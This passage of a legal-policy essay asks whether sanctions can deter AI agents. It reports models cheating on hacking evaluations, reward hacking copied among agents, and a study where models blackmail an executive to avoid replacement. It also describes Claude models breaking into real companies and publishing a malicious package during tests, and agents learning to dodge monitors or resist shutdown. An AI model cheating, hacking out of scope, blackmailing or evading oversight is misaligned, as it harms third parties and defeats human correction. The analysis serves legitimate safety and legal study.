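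In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin reviews research on what happened when sentences became more severe, and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. This is evidence against saving money on police and courts by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more harshly, although under the short rule a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the punishment and deter just as many people. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, young people did not offend noticeably less on turning 18, when they became liable to adult punishment. By contrast, a randomized trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines found that the imminent threat of even a short stay in jail was a powerful reason to pay.

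Becker explains such a pattern by suggesting that offenders like taking risks. Nagin's explanation is that much of what makes an arrest unpleasant comes from outside the courts. Friends and family disapprove, and the person loses social and economic standing, however light the sentence. Still, detection has to lead to something unpleasant to deter anyone. Nagin points out that the researchers who ran the trial on unpaid fines called their result "the miracle of the cells", not the miracle of certainty.

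Software is easy to monitor, so an operator that logs every step its AI agent takes may be almost certain to discover a wrong. But unlike an employee, an agent has no family to disappoint, so even certain detection would not deter it unless detection led to something the agent tries to avoid.

### Why the law punishes employees when their firm already pays

A firm that pays for the harm its employees do has a good reason to discipline them, but the state may need to punish them as well. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, explain that the penalties a firm can threaten are often too small to deter its employees. Dismissal hurts only until the employee finds another job, and a lawsuit can recover only the assets that the firm can find. If the employee worked in a team, the firm may not know whom to blame.

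In their example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if she is careful, and being careful costs her $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile for society because it avoids $15,000 of expected harm. For the employee, it reduces the chance of punishment by three percentage points, so it is worth the effort only if an accident would cost her more than about $66,700. The firm can at most withhold her pay of $32,323, so she is better off being careless, even though her employer must pay for all the harm.

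Now suppose the state can also fine her $100,000. It can collect money that the firm could not, because people facing jail if they don't pay will empty their savings and borrow from relatives. With the fine added to her lost wages, an accident costs her more than $130,000, so she takes care. The firm must pay her somewhat more for accepting this risk, but it still prefers that the state fine her, because it pays for far fewer accidents.

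Polinsky and Shavell also consider making the firm pay more than the harm it caused. This generally does not help, because the firm already wants careful employees, and a larger penalty does not let it threaten them with harsher punishment. At most, the firm might watch employees more closely or pay them higher wages so that they have more to lose.

An AI agent is an extreme version of the employee in this example. It has no pay or savings, so there is no money to threaten to take from it. But Polinsky and Shavell assume that the firm cannot see how careful its employees are, whereas an operator can read its agent's log. The operator can also build a precaution into the software instead of persuading the agent to take it, as it would have to persuade an employee. So a larger fine on the operator may well prevent accidents, but it would do so by making people change the agent, which itself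 has nothing at stake.

### What a sanction needs in order to deter

Becker's rule works only if several things are true of the person who makes the choice. She has to have some estimate of the chance and size of the punishment. The punishment has to be bad by her own standards, since *f* is what it costs her. The person who decides on the offense also has to be the one who bears the punishment, and comparing the two has to affect what she does. A sanction can therefore deter if:

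- the chooser knows about it and has some idea how likely it is;
- it takes something the chooser values;
- it falls on the same continuing agent that made the choice;
- it weighs in the choice at the time.

A sales assistant preparing a bid for a contract might find a rival's price list on a badly protected server, which she could read by guessing a password. An AI agent doing the same job might have the same opportunity.

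The assistant and the AI agent probably both know that guessing the password is illegal. The agent may know the law better, because the text used to train language models includes statutes, judgments and news stories about convicted hackers. But knowing the law does little by itself to deter even people. One study that Nagin describes found that when young American men became legal adults, their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft rose by about five percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they behaved differently.

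The two differ much more in what they have to lose. The law or her employer can take away the assistant's wages, career, reputation or liberty, but the AI agent has none of these. Kolt observes that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter them. Kolt adds that some may be equally insensitive to reputation.

A penalty deters a language model if the model's training or instructions lead it to act in ways that avoid the penalty. Kolt cites Lemley and Casey's view that a penalty deters a robot only if its code counts the penalty as a cost. That condition is too narrow for a language model, because nobody writes out a list of costs for it to consult.

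A developer could try to make an agent care about its own money and freedom, but Kolt warns that this might backfire. An agent that protected its own money would have a conflict of interest with the user whose money it was spending, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Proposals to give AI systems assets that they could lose have to overcome this problem.

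The threat of dismissal may also deter an AI agent less because its run can end before anyone discovers what it did. The assistant who guesses the password and reads the price list in March knows that her employer can still dismiss her if it finds out in June. The AI agent's run may end as soon as it submits the bid, leaving only a log by June.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI app speed up a slow internet connection. The app sets dozens of AI agents to work. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's network. By then, some of the AI agents no longer exist, and no company's system reports having approved the connection.

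Even if the agents still existed, it would be hard to say whether to punish one run of the model, every copy now running, or the weights (the file of numbers from which all the copies start). Arbel and colleagues explain why this matters with a story about twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly take the blame while Betty carries on, so a threat works only if it covers both.

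If each copy of a model pursues only its own task, punishing a later copy for what an earlier one did is like punishing one twin for what the other did. If all the copies pursue one shared goal, switching off one of them is a small setback, because the others keep going. Arbel and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, partly because nobody can read a model's goals directly from its weights, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

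Finally, the sanction has to affect the choice at the time it is made. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers from the US Justice Department's research agency, defines deterrence as "a theory of choice," so it hardly applies when someone acts without choosing. The Ohio court made this point about the motorcycle accident. The sales assistant, sitting at her desk, has plenty of time to think about her job. An AI agent might know about a penalty without that knowledge affecting what it does. For example, it might summarize the hacking statute correctly and then guess the password anyway.

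Many of the harms that AI agents do are also mistakes. Kolt argues that incentives are aimed at the wrong problem here, because an agent that gives a customer false information about a company's policy lacks competence, not motivation. This is only partly right, because sanctions also make people more careful about mistakes, which is the subject of Polinsky and Shavell's article. An oil tanker's captain does not want to spill the oil, but may check the chart again if more is at stake. An AI agent can also check its work, and the one that ordered forty workstations might have noticed the limit if it had reread its instructions. The threat of a penalty could in principle make an agent check its work more often, if avoiding the penalty mattered to its goal.

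### A fine that somebody else pays

The law can still fine the operator, and the agent may take that into account. Some invented numbers help to show when it would.

Suppose that reading the rival's price list would make the bid worth $10,000 more to the operator. There is a 20% chance that someone finds out, in which case a court would fine the operator $200,000. The expected fine is $40,000, four times the gain, so an operator who knew about the plan would forbid it on financial grounds alone.

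But the agent makes the decision. Assume that it counts the whole gain, because winning valuable contracts is its task, and that it gives each dollar its operator loses a weight *w*. A weight of 0 means that it ignores the operator's losses, and a weight of 1 means that they count as much as the gain. The agent's score for reading the price list is:

$$10{,}000 - w \times 0.2 \times 200{,}000 = 10{,}000 - 40{,}000w$$

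The agent goes ahead if the score is positive and refrains if it is negative. The score is exactly zero when *w* is 0.25.

For comparison, the table includes a sales assistant who does not care about her employer at all. She would receive the $10,000 as a commission, and losing her job would cost her $60,000.

| Who decides | Expected loss that counts | Score | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| AI agent, weight 0 | $0 | +$10,000 | Reads the list |
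| AI agent, weight 0.1 | $4,000 | +$6,000 | Reads the list |
| AI agent, weight 0.5 | $20,000 | −$10,000 | Refrains |
| AI agent, weight 1 | $40,000 | −$30,000 | Refrains |
| Sales assistant, weight 0 | $12,000 of her own | −$2,000 | Refrains |

A larger fine can deter an agent that gives any weight to its operator's losses. An $800,000 fine is enough if that weight is above 0.0625. If the weight is zero, no fine will deter the agent.

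Operator liability therefore affects the agent's own decision only through its loyalty, meaning the weight it gives to the operator's losses. The worrying case is an agent without that loyalty. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool OpenAI's scorer. The prospect of a fine on OpenAI could have restrained them only if they gave weight to OpenAI's interests, and they were already acting against those interests. When an employee's loyalty fails, her fear of dismissal or prison is a second safeguard, which the AI agents in this example lack.

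Loyalty is not a complete safeguard either. An agent with a weight of 1 would still read the price list if it thought the chance of discovery was below 0.05, because the expected fine would then be less than $10,000. The bus driver in *Limpus* broke the rules for his employer's benefit, and a loyal AI agent might do the same. If the agent could delete the server's access records, the fine would also give it a reason to do so, because deleting them could lower the chance of discovery.

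An AI agent with nothing to lose will not necessarily break into every server it finds. Plenty of people would leave the price list alone without thinking about the risk, and a developer can train a model to refuse such things whatever the expected gain. Becker's model includes a person's willingness to break the law, and he noted that education might make people more law-abiding without any change in punishment. But this kind of restraint does not come from the sanction, so if training has made an AI agent unwilling to hack, raising the operator's fine will not make it more unwilling, although it may encourage the company to train the next model more carefully.

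### Can a threat work on anything that has a goal?

Arbel and colleagues think the law can influence AI agents directly. In their view, agents are useful because they pursue goals and adapt when something gets in the way. A coding agent finds another software library if one is unavailable, and moves its work to the cloud if the computer is too slow. Obstacles like these already change what the agent does, and Arbel and colleagues see a legal sanction as one more. If an agent learns of a penalty that would set back its goals, it should look for another way to reach them.

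For the argument to hold, the agent only has to learn that a sanction would help or hinder its goals. It does not have to respect the law, be conscious or feel fear. Even *E. coli* bacteria swim toward nutrients and away from toxins.

They also explain why it would be useful to influence the agent itself. Suppose a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, and the law could hold only Wal-Mart responsible. The company usually could not have known the employee's plan, and it cannot watch everyone all the time. The employee knows the plan and can prevent the killings by not carrying it out. People who use AI agents are in much the same position as Wal-Mart, because checking every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

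Arbel and colleagues are right that deterrence doesn't require consciousness. None of its conditions requires feelings, since an agent can "value" an outcome merely in the sense of working to bring it about. Their argument also shows why nobody has to write a penalty into an agent's code, since the agent could read about the penalty while working and change its plan.

Most legal sanctions would not hinder what current agents are trying to do. If an agent's goal is to submit a winning bid by Friday, shutting it down on Saturday or fining its operator in June does not make the bid any less successful. A slow computer, by contrast, changes the agent's behavior because it delays the task while the agent is still working on it.

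Arbel and colleagues could accept this, because their claim applies only if the sanction affects the agent's goals. Much of their article proposes a way to make sure it does, by letting AI systems run a new kind of company whose property a court could take.

They could also reply that the Friday deadline makes the case too easy. An agent that manages a warehouse for years will keep needing computing power, access to a bank account and its user's trust, and losing any of these would interfere with its work. Arbel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If the warehouse agent has unfinished work and can plan ahead, it has a reason to avoid being shut down, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. Even an agent with a short task might have wider goals. If its training led it to care whether later copies of the model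 go on helping people, a threat to withdraw the model could matter to it.

This reply refutes the claim that sanctions can never deter an AI agent, but it makes deterrence depend on the agent having long-term goals, and agents with such goals are the hardest to control. They have a reason to avoid penalties, which they can do by obeying the law, concealing what they did, or preventing anyone from switching them off. Human offenders also hide evidence, but unlike AI agents, they can't copy themselves to another computer. Sanctions can deter an agent with long-term goals only while people can detect what it does and impose the penalty.

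A court would also need to know what to threaten an AI agent with. It can assume that almost all people dislike poverty and prison, but an AI agent's goals, as Arbel and colleagues emphasize, emerge from its training data, the rewards it received, the developer's and user's instructions and its surroundings, and nobody fully controls or observes this mixture. They suggest that every AI agent needs computing power, whatever its goal. Taking that away is the best candidate for a sanction, but the threat would do little to deter an agent that expects to finish before anyone can take the computers away.

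The argument therefore holds only for an agent whose goals outlast its task. Finding out whether today's models have such goals, and how they respond to a threat, requires experiments.

### Retraining, shutdown and the expectation of them

After an incident, a developer may retrain the model or withdraw it, much as an employer may retrain or dismiss an employee. Changing or removing a system prevents harm in a different way from threatening to do so, so calling these steps the AI agent's punishment can mislead.

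Nagin separates three ways in which prison might prevent crime. It keeps offenders away from potential victims (incapacitation). The threat of it may discourage people from offending (deterrence, in the sense used here). The experience of it may also change how former prisoners behave, but the evidence suggests that a prison term, compared with punishments outside prison, either makes no difference to reoffending or increases it slightly.

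Shutting down an AI system is a form of incapacitation, which prevents further actions whether or not the system had any information about the planned shutdown. Retraining is closer to punishment because it is meant to change later conduct, but it does not depend on the agent remembering a penalty and deciding whether to risk another, as a former prisoner does. It changes the model's weights, and the retrained model may behave better even if it has no record of the incident and does not expect a penalty for repeating it.

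Suppose a developer retrains any model that breaks into a server, but the model has no information about this policy. The policy cannot deter the model, though retraining will work just as well as it would if the model had that information. Now suppose the developer announces the policy but does not intend to carry it out. If the model's behavior depends on the consequences it predicts, the announcement might prevent a break-in even though the developer never retrains the model.

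Whether the expectation of retraining deters an agent depends on the agent's goals. An agent that is only trying to submit a bid has no reason to avoid retraining afterwards, but one that is trying to keep future copies pursuing its current goals does, because retraining could replace those goals. That agent might leave the server alone, or it might break in and try harder to avoid detection.

Promises raise the same problem as threats. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of models it retires, partly because some models had acted to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this can make a model more willing to accept shutdown only if what Anthropic preserves shares the goals of the agent resisting shutdown. If each conversation is a separate agent with its own unfinished task, storing the weights does not help finish that task.

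Training can also produce something that resembles deterrence. Arbel and colleagues compare it to scolding a puppy for urinating in the house. The owner wants the puppy to stop urinating indoors, but it may learn only to avoid the living room and use the bedroom instead. Similarly, a developer might penalize a model each time a monitoring program catches it breaking into a server. The model might then stop breaking into servers altogether, or it might stop only where it predicts the monitor will catch it. In the second case, the developer has trained the agent to respond to the risk of detection, much like Becker's offender, instead of training it not to hack.

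When retraining works, it has a great advantage over legal sanctions on people. A developer can correct a fault in every new copy of a model at once, while dismissing one dishonest assistant does not make the others honest. But the developer has to discover the fault first, often after it has harmed somebody. The sales assistant's fear of losing her job restrains her before she has done anything wrong, even when she finds an opportunity her employer never thought of, such as a rival's price list behind a weak password. If an AI agent has no such fear, its developer has to train a restraint that carries over to situations nobody listed in advance, or its operator has to keep the agent from reaching the rival's server.

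## What do AI models do when threatened with consequences?

Researchers can threaten a language model by adding one sentence to its prompt, the text that sets its task. They can therefore give the same agent the same temptation hundreds of times and change only the threat, which no criminologist could do with people. Interpreting the results is harder than running the experiment, because the model can also infer from a threat what the person who wrote the prompt wants. A model that behaves better after a threat may have responded to the penalty or only to a clearer instruction. If it did respond to the penalty, it may have done so for its operator's sake.

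### Tips, threats and insider trading

In late 2023 a social media post suggested that chatbots give better answers to users who promise a tip. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested offers of $1 to $1,000, and a warning that no tip was coming, on GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. None of these models could have received or spent the money. In the third of their *Prompting Science Reports* (2025), Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School tested both threats and tips on newer models. Neither threats nor tips generally made a significant difference to scores on difficult exam questions. This is weak evidence about deterrence, because a model that is already answering as well as it can cannot respond to a threat by doing better, whereas an agent tempted to break a rule can choose not to.

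In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 play a stock trader at a simulated firm that badly needed profits, and gave it an illegal inside tip about a merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip, but less often when the prompt described a higher risk of getting caught. Becker's theory of crime predicts the same of a human trader. But the money at stake was the firm's, so the result also fits an agent that tries to limit its firm's losses, or one that imitates nervous traders in its training text.

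In one simulation from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an agent with access to a company's email learned that an executive was planning to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes tried to blackmail him. Arbel and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI systems have goals nobody intended, and it does suggest that the prospect of replacement can change what a model does. But the executive was going to replace the agent however well it behaved, so the study didn't test deterrence. If anything, it is a reason to be wary of threats, because an agent that wants to avoid a penalty may find that attacking the person who imposes it works better than obeying.

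Arbel and colleagues also built a simulation in which readers can change the legal incentives and see how real language models respond. They offer it to skeptics as a demonstration, not as a measured result. A model that adjusts to the payoffs in a simulation shows that it can work out which choice an incentive favors. During a real job, an agent would also have to consider the law unprompted and weigh it against finishing the job.

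### A threat of automatic failure

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing deterrence in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models from seven companies the same 23 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent had to exploit a weakness in a program to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Cheating was easy because the agents could search the web, where other people had published solutions.

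Each model attempted all 23 exercises under three different prompts. The first had no instruction about cheating. The second told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the test's files. The third said the evaluation was monitored, listed four kinds of forbidden action, and threatened "automatic failure" for any of them, even if the agent found the right flag. The table gives the average share of exercises in which agents tried to cheat, and the shares for five of the models.

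| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Threat of failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% | 69.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2% | no valid run | 43.5% |

More than half of the average fall came with the second prompt, which contained no threat, so the threat may have had less effect than the total fall suggests. The third prompt added a penalty, a claim that someone was watching, and a longer and more exact list of what not to do, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A model might have read "do not search for the solution" as still allowing a search on the name of the competition. The longer list would leave less room for that reading, whether or not the model gave any weight to failing.

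Some models barely responded to any of the prompts. Gemini 3 Flash cheated more than twice as often after the polite instruction and never after the threat, which is hard to explain with any simple account of incentives. Each model tried each exercise only once per prompt, so a single exercise changes a rate by more than four percentage points and small differences mean little. Gemini 3 Flash's increase after the polite instruction was larger, at nine exercises.

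Much of the cheating was also unnecessary. With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight exercises honestly and passed eleven more by cheating. When the prompt asked it to play fair, it solved twenty honestly. A human student who behaved like this would seem willing to work honestly and unafraid of punishment, but in the habit of taking the shortest route until somebody mentioned a rule.

Even if the threat did account for part of the improvement, it met the conditions for deterrence, unlike most legal sanctions on an agent. The same agent that was deciding whether to cheat would fail the task, and would fail it immediately. The closest legal equivalent may be a rule that takes away whatever the agent gained by breaking the law, such as a tender rule that disqualifies any bid prepared with stolen information. An agent trying to win the contract would then have its own reason not to steal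 a rival's price list, if it expected the customer to find out. Even under the third prompt, though, eight of the 22 models passed at least one exercise by cheating.

### When another agent gets caught

Punishment is also supposed to deter people who hear about it. Vaid (2026) looked at something similar among AI agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

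Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. In experiments that changed only the label, most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected. Rejection by an AI reviewer seems to have discouraged more of them, though 34% still cheated. Agents were also given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

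After seeing a teammate's cheat rejected, these agents mostly learned how to cheat rather than that cheating was risky. Rejection is a mild penalty, and it fell on the teammate, so the result doesn't rule out that a harsher penalty would work. Still, an agent that wants its work accepted has a reason not to copy a cheat that has just failed, even if it doesn't care what happens to its teammate.

### Four break-ins by Claude

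After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. By September 2026 it had found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic describes them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

All four began as capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside firm. According to the prompts, the agent had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. The models ran without the security filters used in the public versions, as is normal in such tests.

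In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and attacked it. In the worst run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down, went looking for it, and broke into a neighboring system that belonged to an unrelated company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target and tried to quit the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times, and in the meantime it broke into a stranger's machine and read someone's personal information.

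The fourth case worries Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers use to install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new packages for danger. One of these systems leaked a credential, which the agent used to enter the company's live database.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had, arguably reasonably, believed everything was a simulation. Anthropic no longer holds that view. The configuration mistake also doesn't explain everything Mythos 5 did that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the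 UK AI Security Institute in which the model had internet access by design and still took unauthorized actions online.

### Did it matter that the targets were real?

Discovering that the target is a real company would matter greatly to a human tester, because the exercise would now be a crime. To find out how the discovery affected the models, Anthropic's researchers restarted the recorded runs at chosen points, edited the model's context, and tallied its next actions.

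The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence. When fresh copies of the model were shown each result from the run separately, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1%. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, strengthening the evidence raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of replays either way. A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route, but it still looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of those replays.

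Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, but it assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise. A registration record showing that the business was several years old therefore made no difference. Stating that access was not permitted did reduce the behavior. The model acted against the company's site in about 69% of unedited replays, in 23% when the site displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and in none when a note in the prompt prohibited it. Most of the remaining activity in the replays with the site notice was reading pages rather than attacking.

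Both models responded to a plain statement from someone else and hardly at all to the facts that would make a person think of the police. This is evidence against the idea that a model's knowledge of criminal law deters it without prompting. The evidence isn't decisive, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and a human who was sure of that wouldn't fear arrest either. Anthropic suspects that this stated belief was partly a rationalization, since the model's answers about it contradicted one another, but it calls its evidence from inside the model weak. The model also admitted possible harm more often when a question was presented as a private note that its operators would not read (27% of answers, against 13%), which is some evidence that its answers depend on who will read them.

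The effect of instructions faded quickly. A reminder to touch only the systems in the task made Mythos 5 stop at once in 90% of replays, but in only 40% when three of the model's own steps came between the reminder and the decision. If that is typical, a warning about legal penalties at the start of a run of ten hours or more might have little effect by the end.

One replay comes close to testing the effect of a penalty. The researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had broken and it gave a valid reason. It then gave up every time within four steps of losing its target. Perhaps the prospect of a penalty had kept it going before. But the same instruction also gave it a way to quit, which may have mattered more than the promise of no penalty. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times and couldn't.

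### From 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page, Faisal, and InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site.

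| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

No court can punish any of these models, so differences in punishment cannot explain differences in their conduct. Differences in what their developers risk don't explain much either. Google answers to the same courts for all three of its models in the table, yet their rates of cheating range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A threat might still affect Gemini 3.8 Flash, since people who live under the same criminal code also differ in how often they break it, and the code still deters some of them. But the table does show that a model can have a very low rate of cheating without facing any sanction.

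Training is the most obvious possible cause, but Gray Swan's figures can't prove it because they compare finished products that differ in many ways. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment on its own models. It deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models, including the regular Opus 4.8, never did.

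The history of Mythos 5 suggests the same conclusion. Anthropic trained two versions of it. The first practiced on some impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The second skipped these exercises and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second because employees found it much more usable, but now considers dropping the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more training of this kind scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, although the law was the same for both.

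There are other possible explanations for a spread as wide as Gray Swan's:

- **Ability.** A model that can't do the job honestly has more reason to cheat, and a very weak one may not manage even that. DeepSeek-R1 never cheated in the hacking exercises, but it never solved more than one of the 23 either. Ability doesn't seem to be the main factor, though. The UK AI Security Institute, in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found that every model it tested for cheating sometimes attempted it, with no clear trend by capability. It attributes the differences largely to training.
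- **How a model reads silence.** With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated more than any other model in the hacking exercises, and with the plain instruction it was among the better ones. A ranking can therefore depend on what the prompt happens to mention.
- **Recognizing a test.** A model that detects an evaluation might behave better in it than at work. Anthropic's models complicate this worry. In its simulated hacking exercises, they took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had written that something around them was fake, so for them a convincing test might lower the rate.
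- **The definition of cheating.** Deleting a colleague's file may be carelessness. A test that counts it will rank models partly by how careful they are.

The first of these is about the model, and training also shapes the second and third. Only the last is purely about the test. Training therefore seems to account for most of the spread, although nobody has measured its share.

### The experiment that is missing

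No study has yet shown that an AI agent obeyed the law because it expected a sanction on itself. Researchers could test this with a fairly simple experiment. While preparing a bid, an agent would find a rival's price list behind a weak password, and its instructions would forbid it to guess the password, using the same words in every run. The researchers would then add one sentence, warning the agent in some runs that a court will fine the operator $200,000 if anyone finds out, in others that the developer will withdraw the model in June, and in others that the customer will disqualify the bid. In a fourth group of runs, the added sentence would be the same length but about something harmless. The researchers would also vary the chance of discovery from 1% to 90%.

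If the larger risk of a fine reduced the break-ins, the agent would be giving weight to its operator's losses. If the withdrawal reduced them, that would be evidence that the agent has goals that outlast the task. If only disqualification reduced them, the agent would be giving weight only to the success of the bid. If the harmless sentence worked as well as the others, the improvement would have come from the wording. The main difficulty is making the agent treat the fine, the customer and the rival as real, because Mythos 5 found reasons to treat even the actual internet as unreal.

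## Could the law punish the AI itself?

A court that wanted to punish the agents behind the Hugging Face attack would find nothing to take from them. To change that, some legal scholars have proposed charging AI systems with crimes, making them put up deposits, and allowing them to own property or run companies. But an AI system with enough money or rights for a sanction to matter can also use them in the meantime, possibly against the people trying to restrain it.

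### Putting an AI on trial

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott, 2020) examines cases in which an AI system does what would be a crime for a person but no human is criminally liable, a gap Weil later warned about. Most lawyers doubt that software can act voluntarily or have a guilty mind. Abbott replies that the law already convicts companies, which have no minds of their own. In 1909, the US Supreme Court upheld the New York Central railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its staff had arranged for a sugar shipper, treating the employees' intentions as the railroad's. Some offenses, such as selling contaminated food, often require no guilty mind. Abbott concludes that no quick theoretical argument rules out punishing an AI.

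The comparison with companies is limited. The court could attribute an intention to the railroad because some of its employees had one. In Abbott's cases no human has the intention, so a court would have to find it in the model. The fine also cost the railroad's shareholders money, and its managers could stop the rebates, whereas an AI system has no shareholders or managers of its own.

What the sentence would be is also unclear. A judge could order someone to delete, suspend or retrain the model, but the developer can do all of that without a trial. An order to delete a model that cost a billion dollars to train would make other developers more careful, but it would be deterring them rather than the model, and a billion-dollar fine would do that just as well.

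Abbott sees some value in the condemnation that a conviction expresses, but decides against punishing AI because doing so could have serious drawbacks and would require radical changes to the law. Abbott prefers modest changes to criminal law for people, and wider civil liability. That approach seems right for today's systems. For example, a legislature could make it an offense to run a hacking test on a network that isn't properly cut off from the internet, and a jury wouldn't have to decide what a model intended.

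The public may be dissatisfied if the law doesn't punish the AI itself. Lima and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,559 people in two studies. Participants wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm, even though they didn't think the agents had mental states or expect punishment to deter them or give them what they deserved. Participants were also unwilling to grant the agents assets or physical independence, which fines and imprisonment would require. People may simply want the harm condemned, which a court can do in a judgment against a company.

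### Fines and deposits

In *'Hard AI crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) propose deterring AI agents without blaming them. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts, so that nobody, human or artificial, can legitimately be punished. They propose a system of sanctions outside criminal law for what they call a *machina economica*, a machine that, like Becker's offender, counts sanctions against an action when deciding whether to take it.

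If a trading program is built to maximize a score, its developer could define that score as the expected profit minus the expected fine. Unlike a list of forbidden trades, this would cover schemes that nobody thought to list. A regulator could also raise the fine and expect the program to adjust the same day, without retraining.

But Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal requires someone to make the AI system factor the fine into its decisions. A developer with enough control to do this reliably could probably also train the system not to manipulate markets. In the hard cases, the designer's best efforts to prevent harm have already failed, so there is little reason to expect the system to respond to the fine either. The proposal therefore works best on systems whose developers could probably have prevented the harm without it.

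Even an AI system that takes a fine into account needs money to pay it. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, suggests collecting the money in advance by replacing courts with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and release it when a condition is met. An agent that hires another agent to do a calculation would place the payment in the contract, which would release it once it received proof that the calculation was correct.

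A deposit could work similarly for the agent that might steal a rival's price list to win a bid. Stealing the list was worth $10,000, with a 20% chance of discovery. If the customer made every bidder's agent deposit $60,000, and kept the money if it discovered that the agent had used stolen information, the expected loss from stealing would be $12,000, the same as for the sales assistant who could lose her job.

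The deposit makes the money easy to collect, but it doesn't make the agent care about losing it, and the money would normally come from the operator anyway. Deposits also protect only the people who ask for them. The customer can demand one, but the rival with the weak password has no contract with the agent and may never have heard of it. A program can check a calculation, but it cannot easily determine where a bidder got its prices.

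Xu would also let agents pledge their reputations. Each completed job would add to an agent's public score, misconduct would be recorded permanently, and an agent with a good score could offer it as collateral. This might restrain an agent that is trying to stay in business. But Xu also lets every agent create its own identity for free, so an agent with a ruined score can start again under a new identity. It would lose at most the advantage its old score gave it over a blank one.

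### Why an AI with property might prefer peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider a much worse danger than stolen prices. Companies might build human-level AI systems that make and carry out long-term plans in pursuit of goals humans do not want. People would have a reason to switch off or retrain such a system, and it would have a reason to stop them. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can leave the other alone or try to disable it permanently. The table shows invented payoffs with the same structure as that game, with the humans' payoff first in each cell.

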